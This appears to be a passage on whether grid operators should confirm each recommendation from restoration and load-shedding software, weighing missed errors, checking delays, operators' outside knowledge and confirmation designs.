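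Reviewing a program's recommendations also does not reveal what the program has missed, as an example in Dziho's presentation shows. He trained a model to identify buses at risk of abnormal voltage in a test network. In the results for 45 buses, the model flagged 18, of which 16 were at risk, and missed five others that were also at risk. An operator who reviewed only the flagged buses could reject the two false alarms but would not see the five misses, which were among the 27 buses the model had marked as normal.

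Whether confirmation is worth having depends on how many errors the operator catches and how much time the checking takes. Suppose 2 percent of a program's recommended steps are wrong, and each wrong step blacks out the island and costs three hours. The operator also rejects 3 percent of the good recommendations by mistake, at a cost of ten minutes each. The table shows the net time saved by having an operator confirm 1,000 steps:

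| Share of wrong steps the operator catches | Checking delays every step by one minute | Checking causes no delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −934 minutes | +66 minutes |
| 30% | −214 minutes | +786 minutes |
| 60% | +866 minutes | +1,866 minutes |

The last column is more realistic for restoration. After connecting a block of load, operators have to wait for frequency and voltage to settle before the next step, and crews may still be driving to a substation. Operators can use that time to check the next recommendation, so even an operator who catches only one wrong step in ten is slightly useful.

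Operators also have information that the program lacks. In 2003, an evacuation around a refinery blocked several of Detroit Edison's plans for reaching its power plants. A program without that information would have kept recommending routes that crews could not use. Operators are most likely to catch the program's errors in such cases, and thirty seconds may be enough to recognize one.

The argument against confirmation is stronger for load shedding. When frequency is falling quickly, every minute of checking makes things worse, and the operator has little outside information about which of several hundred circuits to open. It may be better for the operator to decide how much load to shed and for the software to shed it within limits set by engineers, much as rotation programs do now. Engineers would then exercise their judgment before the emergency and the operator at its start, without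 having to check each circuit.

A utility can also design the confirmation to require some thought. During restoration, the program could require the operator to enter a next step before it displays its own. Work would continue if the two matched, and a mismatch would give the operator a specific reason to stop and check. This takes a little longer, and it works only if operators can still choose a next step by themselves, so they would need regular drills with the program switched off.
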